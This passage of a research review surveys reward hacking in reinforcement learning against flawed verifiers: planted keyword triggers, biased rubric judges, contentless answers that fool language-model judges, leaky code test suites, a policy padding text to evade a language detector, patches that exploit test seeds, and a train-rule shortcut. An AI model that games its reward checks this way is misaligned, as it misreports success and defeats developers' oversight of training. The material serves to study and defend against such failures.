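The last two triggers have almost the same conditional advantage, but only one visibly harmed the policy. With "reason step by", a phrase from the prompt, the model repeated its instructions over and over and never answered. With "let me verify", the phrase disappeared from the model's outputs and the model learned arithmetic as usual.

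In Moya and colleagues' growth condition, the pull toward accepted errors grows with their share, which suggests why it matters so much how often a phrase appears. OLMo initially answers correctly about 16% of the time. Even if every response containing "let me verify" is wrong, accepted errors are at most 27% of the responses the verifier accepts at the start. For "reason step by", the limit is 44%.

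"Add the first" was the rarest of the four phrases, but it had a positive conditional advantage, so it spread as the policy learned it along with correct solutions. Once every output contained it, the verifier accepted them all and learning stopped. A phrase that tends to appear in correct solutions can therefore do more harm than an equally rare phrase that tends to appear in incorrect ones.

*Checking the Checkers* states that the loss of accuracy in these results follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. The four runs above do not fit that rule. The product is about 0.01 for "add the first" and 0.03 for "to the result", but both runs lost a good deal of accuracy, with "to the result" losing only slightly more. The product is about −0.01 for "let me verify", which lost almost no accuracy, and −0.02 for "reason step by", which lost nearly all of it. The trigram study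 supports roughly sorting triggers by frequency and by the sign of their conditional advantage, but it does not support a formula. Each trigger had only one run, and 18 of the roughly 60 runs hit a time limit before their planned 300 steps.

The starting policy matters as much as the verifier. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the planted error never occurred and the model learned as if the verifier were clean. When the verifier accepted near misses, however, the same model collapsed at every tolerance tested except the tightest, 0.01%, where it plateaued. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did not push it to improve, though that would explain a plateau better than a collapse.

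Some triggers are also hard to produce reliably. When the verifier accepted any response whose length fell within a set range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30%, and training only slowed down. The most damaging ranges were near the length that responses reached under clean training.

### A smaller error that does more harm

In the one-sided near-miss experiment mentioned earlier, the verifier accepted only the half of the original interval above the true answer, or only the half below it. It made some of the original verifier's mistakes and no new ones, yet both models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo.

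Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided reward teaches the policy to overestimate or underestimate. The position of the true answer in the accepted interval supports this. If the verifier accepts answers from 71.7 to 87.6, the true answer, 79.637, is in the middle, so a policy whose arithmetic is off by up to 4 in either direction gets full reward by aiming at it. If the verifier accepts only answers from 79.637 to 87.6, the same policy gets no reward for about half of its near misses when it aims at the true answer. It gets full reward when it aims at 83.6, so it does better by aiming too high.

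### A trigger that works only some of the time

In most of these experiments, the trigger worked every time. Egashira and colleagues also tried triggers that worked 80% or 50% of the time. At 80%, the "python" trigger still impaired training badly but no longer caused a complete collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, as before, then began to recover after about 100 steps, but ended below the level reached with a clean verifier. At 50%, neither model exploited the keyword, and training was only slightly slower than with a clean verifier.

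The noisy-channel model explains the 50% result better than *Checking the Checkers* does. The paper attributes the result to a conditional advantage that is too low, but that cannot be the reason, because conditional advantage depends on true correctness and is the same however often the trigger works. Suppose every response already contains the keyword. If the trigger always works, right and wrong answers earn the same reward, so the policy cannot learn arithmetic from it. If the trigger works 80% of the time, wrong answers pass at a constant rate of 80% and correct ones always pass. The verifier is then a noisy channel with J = 0.2, and the policy can learn arithmetic again, but slowly. At 50%, J would be 0.5, and a correct answer would earn twice as much on average as a wrong one. A small chance of catching each error can therefore prevent a collapse, provided that the chance is independent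 every time.

### Occasional use of a perfect verifier

Egashira and colleagues next tested how often a perfect verifier would have to replace the faulty one, at regular intervals, to prevent the damage. With the perfect verifier on one step in ten, which amounts to 12,800 correct verdicts over a full run, the errors that had caused plateaus did little more than delay learning. The collapse with "python" still occurred, only a little more slowly. Using the perfect verifier on every second step prevented that collapse.

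In most of these runs, the policy kept writing the trigger and the false-positive rate still rose to 100%, but the responses containing the trigger were then also correct. Once the faulty verifier accepted every response, the training steps that used it contributed no gradient, so the policy learned only from the perfect verifier.

As a policy collapses, it has less to learn from once a perfect verifier is introduced. At an accuracy of 0.6%, a group of four responses contains a correct one about 2% of the time, so only one or two of the 64 groups in a step would produce any gradient. This probably explains why the perfect verifier had to be introduced before accuracy had fallen far.

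### A milder test of the channel corrections

Cai and colleagues planted output-dependent errors to test their backward and forward corrections, which assume constant error rates. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a verifier that accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in a standard format and 45% of those in a risky one, such as a decimal or an answer without the required box. The average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were as follows:

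| Training | One attempt | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 39.7% |
| Uncorrected verdicts | 17.6% | 35.4% |
| Backward correction | 31.2% | 43.0% |
| Forward correction | 31.9% | 43.6% |

Both corrections worked well although their main assumption was false, but the planted errors still left correct answers ranked above wrong ones. A correct answer received an average reward of 0.95 in a standard format and 0.55 in a risky one, while a wrong answer received about 0.2 regardless of its content. J was positive for both formats, and the policy could maximize its reward by giving correct answers in the standard format. The false-positive part of the gradient's covariance was close to zero because hashing made the flips effectively random. With the "python" keyword, by contrast, a wrong answer received as much reward as a correct one. *Checking the Checkers* notes that nobody has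 tested either correction against an exploitable false positive. By the earlier derivation, both should fail, because they can only rescale the update.

The size of the improvement is also hard to interpret. Uncorrected training made the model worse than it was before training, which errors of this kind should not do. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, comparable random flips lowered Qwen's score by only a few points. As in the earlier simulation, the corrected runs also left out group standardisation. A run with raw verdicts and no standardisation would help separate the effect of removing standardisation from the effect of the corrections.

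### Biases planted in a judge

For tasks with no answer key, rubric-based reinforcement learning uses a judge model to score each response against a written list of criteria. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in such a judge. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored the response, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the response contained a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a tone of blessing or good wishes, praise of the response itself, and a fixed three-part format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO separately for each feature on each of two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench (medical questions).

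They dated the start of exploitation by two signs. The average bonus had to pass a threshold, and the feature had to appear in a large enough share of the highest-scoring responses. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and took the most common date. In six of the eight runs, the policy exploited the bias:

| Dataset | Planted bias | Start of exploitation | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
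| VerInstruct | Words | Step 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | Step 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | Never | – | – |
| HealthBench | Tone | Step 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Words | Step 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Format | Never | – | – |

With no planted bias, the scores after training were 33.3 on the instruction-following benchmark and 47.4 on HealthBench.

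The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. If 20% of successful responses and 10% of unsuccessful ones contain it, the odds ratio is (0.2/0.8)/(0.1/0.9), or 2.25. Within each dataset, exploitation began earlier when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for good responses also makes whatever accompanies them more common. This agrees with the trigram study, where a rare phrase became more common because it accompanied correct solutions. However, six runs of one small model are not enough to establish a general rule.

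The two studies had different results for features that accompany poor work. In the trigram study, the rare ones disappeared. In Wang and colleagues' study, self-praise had the lowest odds ratio on both datasets, but the policy still exploited it after more than 450 steps. The form of the reward may explain this difference. In the trigram study, a keyword adds nothing to the reward for a correct answer, so a policy that becomes accurate no longer gains from using it. Wang and colleagues add their bonus to the judge's score, so even an excellent response gets a higher reward if it includes self-praise. Training length may also matter, since the trigram runs lasted at most 300 steps.

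Policies exploited the self-praise bias last on both datasets, but it led to the lowest benchmark scores, about 10 points below clean training. Some of the damage did not show up on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which another language-model judge compares responses. The policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5 there, while the policy trained without a planted bias scored 8.5.

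After exploitation began, most of the features spread quickly, but the three-part format did not. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and each of the other three at least 95% of the time. Changing the size of the bonus barely affected how fast the format spread. But the model did not always learn to exploit a feature it could easily produce. It could add good wishes on request 99% of the time, but never learned to do so on VerInstruct. The researchers suspect that such phrases are too rare in answers to those prompts for the policy to sample them during training.

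### From planted errors to natural ones

These experiments show how training responds to a trigger that the policy can find, but not how often real verifiers have such triggers, because the researchers chose them. The trigram study left out every phrase that occurred in fewer than 5% of responses. A natural trigger may be far rarer, and it may work only on some prompts. The runs with a trigger that worked half the time suggest that such details can determine whether training collapses or is only slightly delayed.

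Real verifiers also make several kinds of mistake at once, and their effects do not simply add up. When Egashira and colleagues combined the "Certainly" trigger with the rule against English, and gave the rule precedence, Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped writing "Certainly" and was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely, although "Certainly" alone had only made it plateau.

Natural errors are also harder to measure. Arithmetic answers can be checked exactly, but in Wang and colleagues' study, the clean score for medical advice came from a judge model with its own biases. Conditional advantage and the odds ratio also require someone to name the feature before measuring it. If a judge accepts a wrong argument because it is persuasive, there may be no phrase to search for.

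One of the arithmetic runs contained an error that nobody had planted. The rule against English relied on langdetect, a program that guesses the language of a text. OLMo learned to fill its responses with repeated English words instead of switching to another language, and langdetect no longer classified the responses as English.

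## Do judge models become less accurate as a policy trains against them?

A judge model's parameters stay fixed while a policy trains against it, so its error rate can change only because the policy writes different responses. Wang and colleagues planted biases in a judge and showed that a policy can find them. Testing whether policies also find a judge's natural weaknesses requires comparing its verdicts with a more trusted reference, first on a fixed set of outputs and then on the outputs of the policy trained against it.

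### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

A judge's false-positive rate can rise even if the policy doesn't exploit the judge. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems with known answers and then judge one another's solutions without seeing those answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate, ρ0, was 32% on wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% on those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly every judge showed the same pattern. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other visible mistakes, whereas strong models tend to carry an early mistake through consistently, so their wrong solutions look sound.

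A rise of this kind need not harm training. Suppose a policy improves from 50% to 90% accuracy while ρ0 rises from 32% to 83%, and the judge accepts every correct response. At the start, accepted errors are 16% of all responses and 24% of accepted responses. At the end, they are about 8% of each. The judge misses a much larger fraction of the errors, but the policy makes so few that the reward is more accurate than before. A rising false-positive rate is therefore a poor warning sign on its own, and the share of accepted responses that are wrong is more informative.

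Zhou and colleagues compared different models without training any, so their result only suggests what might happen to a single policy during reinforcement learning. Their judges also had no reference answer, and a judge that can check the final answer against one should be less affected by a well-written argument.

### New credits that a stronger panel rejects

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked a judge's errors during training. Each medical or scientific question came with a rubric, and the judge decided whether the response met each criterion. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and separately against a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different developers graded the same responses, but its grades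 were not used in training.

On the untrained policy's medical responses, the weak judge disagreed with the panel's majority on about 17% of criteria. It wrongly credited 10.3% and wrongly withheld credit on 6.8%. The strong judge wrongly credited 4.8% and wrongly withheld credit on 3.2%. (Like Cai and colleagues' 33.6%, these are shares of all judgments, not ρ0 and ρ1.)

During training, the researchers looked every 25 updates at the criteria that the judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected:

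| Domain | Weak judge, start | Weak judge, end | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

The strong judge's figures had no upward trend. The weak judge's did, but this measure can rise even when the judge gives no more wrong credits than before. If 39 of 100 new credits are wrong early in training, and the policy later runs out of improvements so that only 21 new credits are right, the same 39 wrong ones make up 65% of the total. However, the weak judge's reward also kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. Both applied the same rubric to the same responses, so the weak judge must have been giving more and more credit that the panel would not. When the policy trained against the strong judge, the judge's and panel's rewards stayed close together.

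Scores on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, show the same difference. The policy trained against the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. The one trained against the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues also used a language model to sort all 53,447 wrong credits by cause. Three causes each accounted for roughly a third of cases: the judge credited a compound criterion when the response met only part of it, read into the response something it had not stated, or accepted content that was merely on a related topic. This mixture hardly changed during training. It was also nearly the same for the strong judge, which gave about a seventh as many wrong credits. That looks more like selection than learned exploitation, because the policy came to trigger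 the judge's existing mistakes more often. However, the categories are broad, and a new exploit could easily fall into an existing category.

With policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the weak medical judge's figure again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. All three policies belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, because it recurred across model sizes and domains, but the exact figures could well differ with another seed.

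The same experiments produced a warning sign that does not need a panel. The researchers put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less probable those responses were without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to write as if it had seen the rubric. Under the weak judge, it stopped shrinking in mid-training, within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's reward, while the judge's reward kept rising. Moya and colleagues' proof means that no such warning sign can be guaranteed to work, but this one had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's reward in all four main runs.

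### Accurate on fixed outputs, wrong late in training

A judge can also look excellent for hundreds of updates and then fail. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a two-stage verifier. A rule-based checker examined each answer first, and a judge model re-examined only those that the rules rejected. One of the judges was a small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned another copy of it on examples of correct marking, which raised its average precision on the rejected answers from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. (Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.)

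The table gives the whole verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers from DeepScaleR, the training dataset, along with the policy's best average score on six mathematics benchmarks. xVerify is a judge that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning.

| Second stage | Precision | Recall | Policy's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (rules only) | 99.5% | 93.5% | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek judge | 98.6% | 96.8% | 57.3 |
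| Fine-tuned DeepSeek judge | 98.3% | 97.3% | 55.6 |
| xVerify (3 billion parameters) | 99.2% | 97.7% | – |

A developer could not tell from the table's two middle columns that the fine-tuned judge would fail during training. Fewer than 2% of the answers it helped to accept were wrong. But Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark the policy's responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint, and after about 450 iterations the training reward jumped while GPT-4o's marks fell steeply. The policy had begun to give answers with no mathematical content, and the judge accepted them. This failure is only partly visible in the table's last column, which uses the best checkpoint of each run.

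The gap between the two reward curves is the share of responses that are wrong but accepted minus the share that are correct but rejected. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on WebInstruct-Verified, a set of general science questions, the gap grew to about 0.2 after some 200 updates. Judged by GPT-4o, at least 20% of the policy's responses were therefore wrong but accepted. The policy scored 35.9 on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 36.4 before training and 41.4 after training with rules alone. The curves also diverged on a second mathematics dataset, at about update 400. *Checking the Checkers* says that nobody has directly measured in reinforcement learning how far fixed tests understate exploitable false positives. These curves come close to doing so, but they show only the difference between the two kinds of error.

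The policy did not learn to exploit the untrained DeepSeek judge during its run, but the judge could still be fooled. When the researchers submitted contentless answers to it directly, it accepted more than a fifth of the answers of several kinds. They suspect their policy was not strong enough to find these weaknesses.

In a later experiment, reported in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested the two judges again with three random seeds. They first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with 14 kinds of contentless answers. They then trained the policy with one of the judges as the only source of reward. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in one, although the fine-tuned judge was again more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9%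 against 93.3%).

Lyu and colleagues predicted which weakness a policy would exploit first by multiplying how often the starting policy produced each kind of answer by how often the judge accepted it. For example, if 2% of the 256 answers in an update are of one kind and the judge accepts 60% of those, training rewards about three of them. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the kind with the highest product. The judge's ordinary accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance.

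These policies had bad habits planted in them, although the judges' weaknesses were natural. Without the planting, no policy exploited a judge within 300 updates (76,800 responses). Huang and colleagues planted nothing, but their policy had written about 3.7 million responses by iteration 450, which gave it far more chances to come across a rare trigger. Problem difficulty also mattered, since Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on problems the policy rarely solved, where a wrong response that the judge accepts is often the only one rewarded in its group.

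### Collapses, and a judge trained to resist them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem when a training run failed. Their judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model that was given a reference answer to compare against. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, until it was writing only stock phrases that might introduce a solution, which the judge consistently rewarded. By the end, according to *Checking the Checkers*, 94% of the outputs were the same phrase.

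A larger judge can be easier to fool. When Zhao and colleagues submitted ten contentless responses to each of a set of general questions, the 72-billion-parameter judge accepted 51% on average, while a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family accepted 9%. In Huang and colleagues' tests, however, the same 72-billion-parameter model accepted only about 1% of contentless answers. The two studies used different questions and different contentless answers, but their instructions to the judge may matter more. Huang and colleagues gave their general-purpose judges a prompt that left out the question and told them to reject nonsense, and Zhao and colleagues also found that leaving out the question helps considerably. A false-positive rate therefore applies to a judge used with a particular prompt.

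The collapse in Zhao and colleagues' paper was a single run. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) gives a better idea of the role of chance because it repeats training against a judge with a two-way verdict over ten seeds. *Checking the Checkers* reports that five of the ten runs on MATH, a set of competition problems, collapsed, and most of those settled on empty responses within about 170 updates. If a judge has an even chance of causing a collapse, a developer will see nothing wrong half the time after one run and one time in eight after three. The clean run with the original DeepSeek judge is weak evidence for the same reason.

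Li, Wu and Liu then fine-tuned the judge to reject responses that had fooled it. Over ten seeds, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the median from 168 to 40. The first average is far above the first median because a few runs had produced most of the false positives, and after fine-tuning there were apparently no such runs. The hardened judge prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused on two datasets. But a new search found other responses that hardened judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. The policies had not found these during training, though a longer run or a different policy might. The result also rests on one combination of policy and judge. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned judges, using the opening sentences of solutions as examples to reject, and brought acceptance of their contentless responses close to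 zero, but they tested this only on fixed responses.

### Why discriminative judges held up better

xVerify is a discriminative judge, meaning that it outputs a verdict directly. Generative judges write out some reasoning first. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with xVerify as the second stage, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks, and the policy's score on a competition mathematics test was still rising near the end. A small difference between the two rewards could in principle hide false positives that false negatives cancel out, but the rising test score makes that unlikely. A smaller version of xVerify accepted almost none of the contentless answers that Lyu and colleagues tried, and none of their policies exploited it.

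Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a response can steer the reasoning that a generative judge writes before its verdict, whereas a discriminative judge writes none. The second is that training a judge only to distinguish correct from incorrect answers teaches it to ignore style. The first explanation seems incomplete, because it does not account for the collapse under the 72-billion-parameter judge, which Zhao and colleagues describe as simply returning yes or no. They also found that asking judges to reason first did not reliably protect them and sometimes made matters worse, which partly fits the first explanation. The second explanation seems more important, but no experiment has separated the two, and xVerify also differs from the other judges in its training data. Fine-tuning a generative judge does not always lead to a poor policy. In the same experiments,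 general-verifier, a generative judge that someone else had fine-tuned for marking, led to a policy score of 57.0, almost as good as with the untrained DeepSeek judge.

### Judges that stayed accurate

Some judges show no decline. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a judge whose reward is its estimated probability that an answer is correct, and compared every reward with an answer key. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the difference stayed flat throughout training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a language-model judge supplied the reward while an exact program scored every response. The policy's true score rose from 0.731 to 0.865 in 150 updates, close to the 0.871 it reached when the exact program supplied the reward.

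These two experiments have the most trustworthy references of any in this section, but they were short. The first covered 25,600 responses per run, about as many as Huang and colleagues' policy wrote in three iterations, and problems with their fine-tuned judge appeared only after hundreds of iterations. The results show that a judge's accuracy doesn't always decline over a short run, but they cannot rule out a rare trigger that the policy had no time to find.

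### When the reference is also a judge

The longer experiments use other language models to judge which answers were correct. Huang and colleagues checked GPT-4o against two human markers on 1,000 ordinary answers and found close agreement. But the policy's answers late in training were not ordinary, and Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o accepts some contentless responses up to 35% of the time. If it also accepted such responses in these experiments, the fine-tuned judge was even less accurate than the curves suggest.

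Mahmoud and colleagues reduced this risk by counting a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, so their figures are probably too low. But judges can share mistakes, and a policy may learn to produce the responses that fool all of them. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which policies trained against reasoning judges also fooled the stronger judge used as the reference.

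Even a panel that applies a rubric perfectly may not measure what the task intends. After medical training against the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy's response on 78.4% without them. Training had made the responses more complete but also longer, less relevant and less factually accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on what a response should contain.

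## Do test suites and rule-based checkers show the same effect?

A weak test suite is the clearest example of output-dependent error. A test suite runs a program on fixed inputs and compares the outputs with stored answers, so its mistakes depend only on what the program does, whereas a judge model can also be influenced by wording. For example, a suite might test a prime-checking function on 7, 10 and 13. A program that only checks whether the number is odd passes all three tests, but wrongly calls 9 prime. It passes every time the policy submits it, while a program that calls every number prime fails every time. The false-positive rate ρ0(x, y) is therefore 1 for the first program and 0 for the second, although both are wrong.

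### How weak are the suites in use?

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each task comes with tests that a repair must pass. Rajan gave the model the bug report, some of the tests and the start of the reference repair, and had it try to write a patch that passed the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the reference repair on further inputs, and counted a task as successfully attacked only if the two behaved differently.

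With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) accepted such a patch. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. (*Checking the Checkers* quotes 28.5% from an earlier version of the audit, which included three tasks whose only passing patches were the reference repair.) A patch that behaves differently is not always wrong. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes lowers the figures to 8.2% and 21.8%.

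These figures come from deliberate attempts to beat the tests. To see what passes in practice, Rajan examined the patches used to train an open coding agent, each of which was included because it passed its task's tests. A model reviewer judged 60 (6.9%) of the 873 patches that differed from the reference repair to be wrong. The same procedure gave 5.4% and 2.3% on two other training sets. No person checked these labels, and a second model reviewer disagreed with about a fifth of the first reviewer's labels on the main set.

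Many of the wrong patches were incomplete repairs, but a few targeted the tests. One recognised the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a prepared table. Rajan did not train a model on the faulty tests, so the audit does not show whether training makes such patches more common.

### An experiment with two sets of tests

Zhang (2026) tested this directly in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. The experiment used MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about a hundred tests per exercise. Two groups of runs, or arms, started from the same model and trained on the same 250 exercises with the same seeds and settings. The only difference was the reward, which came from the original MBPP tests in the leaky arm and from the extra tests in the hardened arm.

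Each arm consisted of five training runs with different seeds. Each run lasted 400 GRPO steps, with eight responses per exercise and no KL penalty. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, and Zhang repeated the design with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The trained models from both arms then attempted 292 exercises they had not trained on, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, a similar collection. Zhang marked all of these attempts with the extra tests.

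Zhang preregistered the main questions, fixing the measures and thresholds in writing before seeing the data, so the results on those questions are confirmatory. Zhang's later analyses are exploratory and deserve less weight, because anyone who tries enough analyses will find some pattern by chance.

### The confirmatory results

The leaky tests did little measurable harm. On the held-out exercises, the hardened arm finished 0.20 points ahead, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points. Zhang had set out to rule out a gap of 1.5 points or more. The bound was also below that threshold for the other two models, although Llama's exceeded that threshold on the MBPP exercises alone.

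The bound is less reassuring given how little the policy learned. Both Qwen arms improved by only about two points over the untrained model, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain.

A small audit before training predicted on which exercises the original tests would reward bad programs. Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and checked them against extra tests. A program is flagged here if it passed the original tests but failed an extra one. (Zhang calls these programs false positives, but some turned out to be correct.) Across 216 exercises, the flagged share of passing programs before training had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the flagged share of rewarded programs during training, or 0.79 after controlling for difficulty. On the 77 training exercises where the audit had found a flagged program, 45.9% of rewarded programs were flagged,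 compared with 2.1% on the others.

The flagged share of rewards did not clearly grow during training. With Qwen, it averaged 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a trend Zhang could not distinguish from zero. With DeepSeek, it fell slightly.

Since 400 steps might have been too few, Zhang preregistered new runs of 800 steps with DeepSeek and Llama, using three seeds per arm. The main measure was the share of groups in which every rewarded response was flagged, so that all the positive advantage went to flagged programs. This share did not grow reliably in any of the 12 runs. Zhang describes growth as refuted at twice the original length, but the evidence supports this only for DeepSeek, where the test had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 3.4 points over the run. With Llama, the test would more likely than not have missed a four-point rise. The longer runs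 also used the same 250 exercises, so the results may not hold for other tasks.

### The exploratory results

During training, the leaky arm earned reward on about 58.8% of its responses and the hardened arm on 50.4%. This is an inflation of 8.37 points, with no comparable gap on held-out exercises. Flagged programs made up 8.82% of the leaky arm's responses, or about 15% of those it got reward for. (Zhang at one point describes the 8.82% as a share of rewarded responses, but the counts fit only a share of all responses.)

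Zhang classified all 2,821 flagged Qwen programs under written rules that a person had approved, and confirmed 1,342 of them (47.57%) as wrong. These confirmed errors made up about 7% of the programs rewarded in the leaky arm. Many of the other flagged programs had failed because of faults in the extra tests. In one exercise, the task is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters, but a bug in the reference solution gave 48 of the 102 extra tests wrong expected answers, such as 0 instead of 1 for "Aaa". As Zhang revised the rules, the estimate of the share that were wrong fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57%. The final estimate has a wide 95% interval, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the errors cluster in a few exercises. The faulty tests also caused the hardened arm's verifier to reject some correct programs, so the experiment does not compare a leaky suite with a perfect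 one.

Training seems to have selected errors the models already made, rather than taught them to exploit the verifier. Zhang examined 11 persistent sources of error and sampled programs from the untrained models on the same exercises. For nine of the 11, flagged programs from the untrained models gave the characteristic wrong output at least as often as flagged programs from the trained models. Pure reweighting also predicts a constant share of errors among rewarded responses.

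However, the constant share is only weak evidence against the noisy-channel model. That model predicts a falling share, because an improving policy makes fewer mistakes of every kind. But if accuracy rises from 48% to 52%, the flagged share would fall only from 16% to 14%, which is hard to detect in runs this short.

A policy can also become more likely to write an error before the change shows up in its samples. Zhang therefore used DeepSeek and Llama to compare how much training had raised the log-probabilities of flagged and correct programs of similar length. Training did not detectably favour the flagged programs, but the smallest detectable difference was 0.001 to 0.0024 in log-probability per token. A difference of that size would raise the probability of a flagged 100-token program relative to a correct one by 10% to 27%, so a slow drift could have gone unnoticed.

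The table compares the three models. A leaky exercise is one where the audit found at least one flagged program.

| Measure | Status | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between audit and training | Confirmatory | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Flagged share of rewards, leaky exercises minus others | Confirmatory | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Flagged programs confirmed wrong | Exploratory | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
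| Hardened arm's lead on held-out leaky exercises | Exploratory | 1.60 points | −1.39 points | Positive but uncertain |

The last row gives no consistent sign of harm. Qwen's leaky arm did worse on exercises with weak tests, but DeepSeek's did better. Llama's high share of confirmed errors is the least reliable figure in its row, because Zhang audited that model's programs least thoroughly. For DeepSeek, Zhang preregistered that replication would require at least 10% confirmed errors, and the result easily met that threshold.

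### Why did the errors not take over?

Zhang's results are evidence against the claim that a policy will inevitably exploit any weakness in its verifier. The leaky suite rewarded wrong programs throughout training, yet the policy did not shift toward producing them. Several features of the experiment could explain this, and some would not hold in larger training runs.

The runs were short. Zhang's counts imply 16 responses per step, so a 400-step run produced 6,400 responses and covered each exercise about three times. When Egashira and colleagues planted a near-miss error in an arithmetic checker, the false-positive rate approached 100% after about 12,800 responses, as many as each of Zhang's 800-step runs produced. The gain of only two points also fits this explanation, since it suggests that the policy barely changed and so had little opportunity to get worse.

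The models were also small. Size alone cannot be the explanation, because the planted keyword "python" made a model with only 1.7 billion parameters collapse. But finding a hole in a test suite takes more skill than writing a keyword, and Rajan's stronger attacker succeeded on more than twice as many tasks as the weaker one. A larger policy might find holes that Zhang's models never sampled.

The kind of trigger probably matters most. The odd-number program passes only on the prime-number task, and the next exercise would require a different mistake, so no single habit earns undeserved reward across the whole training set. Even on the exercise with the largest persistent source of error, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. Zhang searched the flagged programs for signs of deliberate hacks and found none; the wrong programs look like genuine attempts to solve the exercise.

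This resemblance may have limited the damage. When wrong and correct programs have similar scores, an update that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely by a similar amount. Under the growth condition of Moya and colleagues, the ratio of accepted errors to correct responses barely changes when the scores differ only slightly. The policy also had little chance to learn to distinguish correct programs from wrong ones on the weakest exercises. Where every passing sample in the audit had been flagged, only 14.9% of groups with mixed rewards contained a response that passed both sets of tests. Even in those groups, the leaky tests gave the wrong programs they accepted the same reward as correct ones.

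Zhang's design cannot separate these explanations, because it did not vary the size of the model or the kind of weakness.

Rule-based answer checkers in mathematics usually offer a policy even less to exploit. *Checking the Checkers* reports that at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, and that most of their mistakes are rejecting correct ones. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy on rules alone, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's marks. One audited checker does accept answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger, but a policy that can get that close can probably also get the exact answer.

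### A shortcut that worked on every task

A deterministic checker can still train a policy to do the wrong thing, as Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Their tasks describe a set of trains and ask for a logical rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker applies the answer to those trains and accepts it if every train is labeled correctly. An answer that only lists the eastbound trains by name therefore passes without stating a rule.

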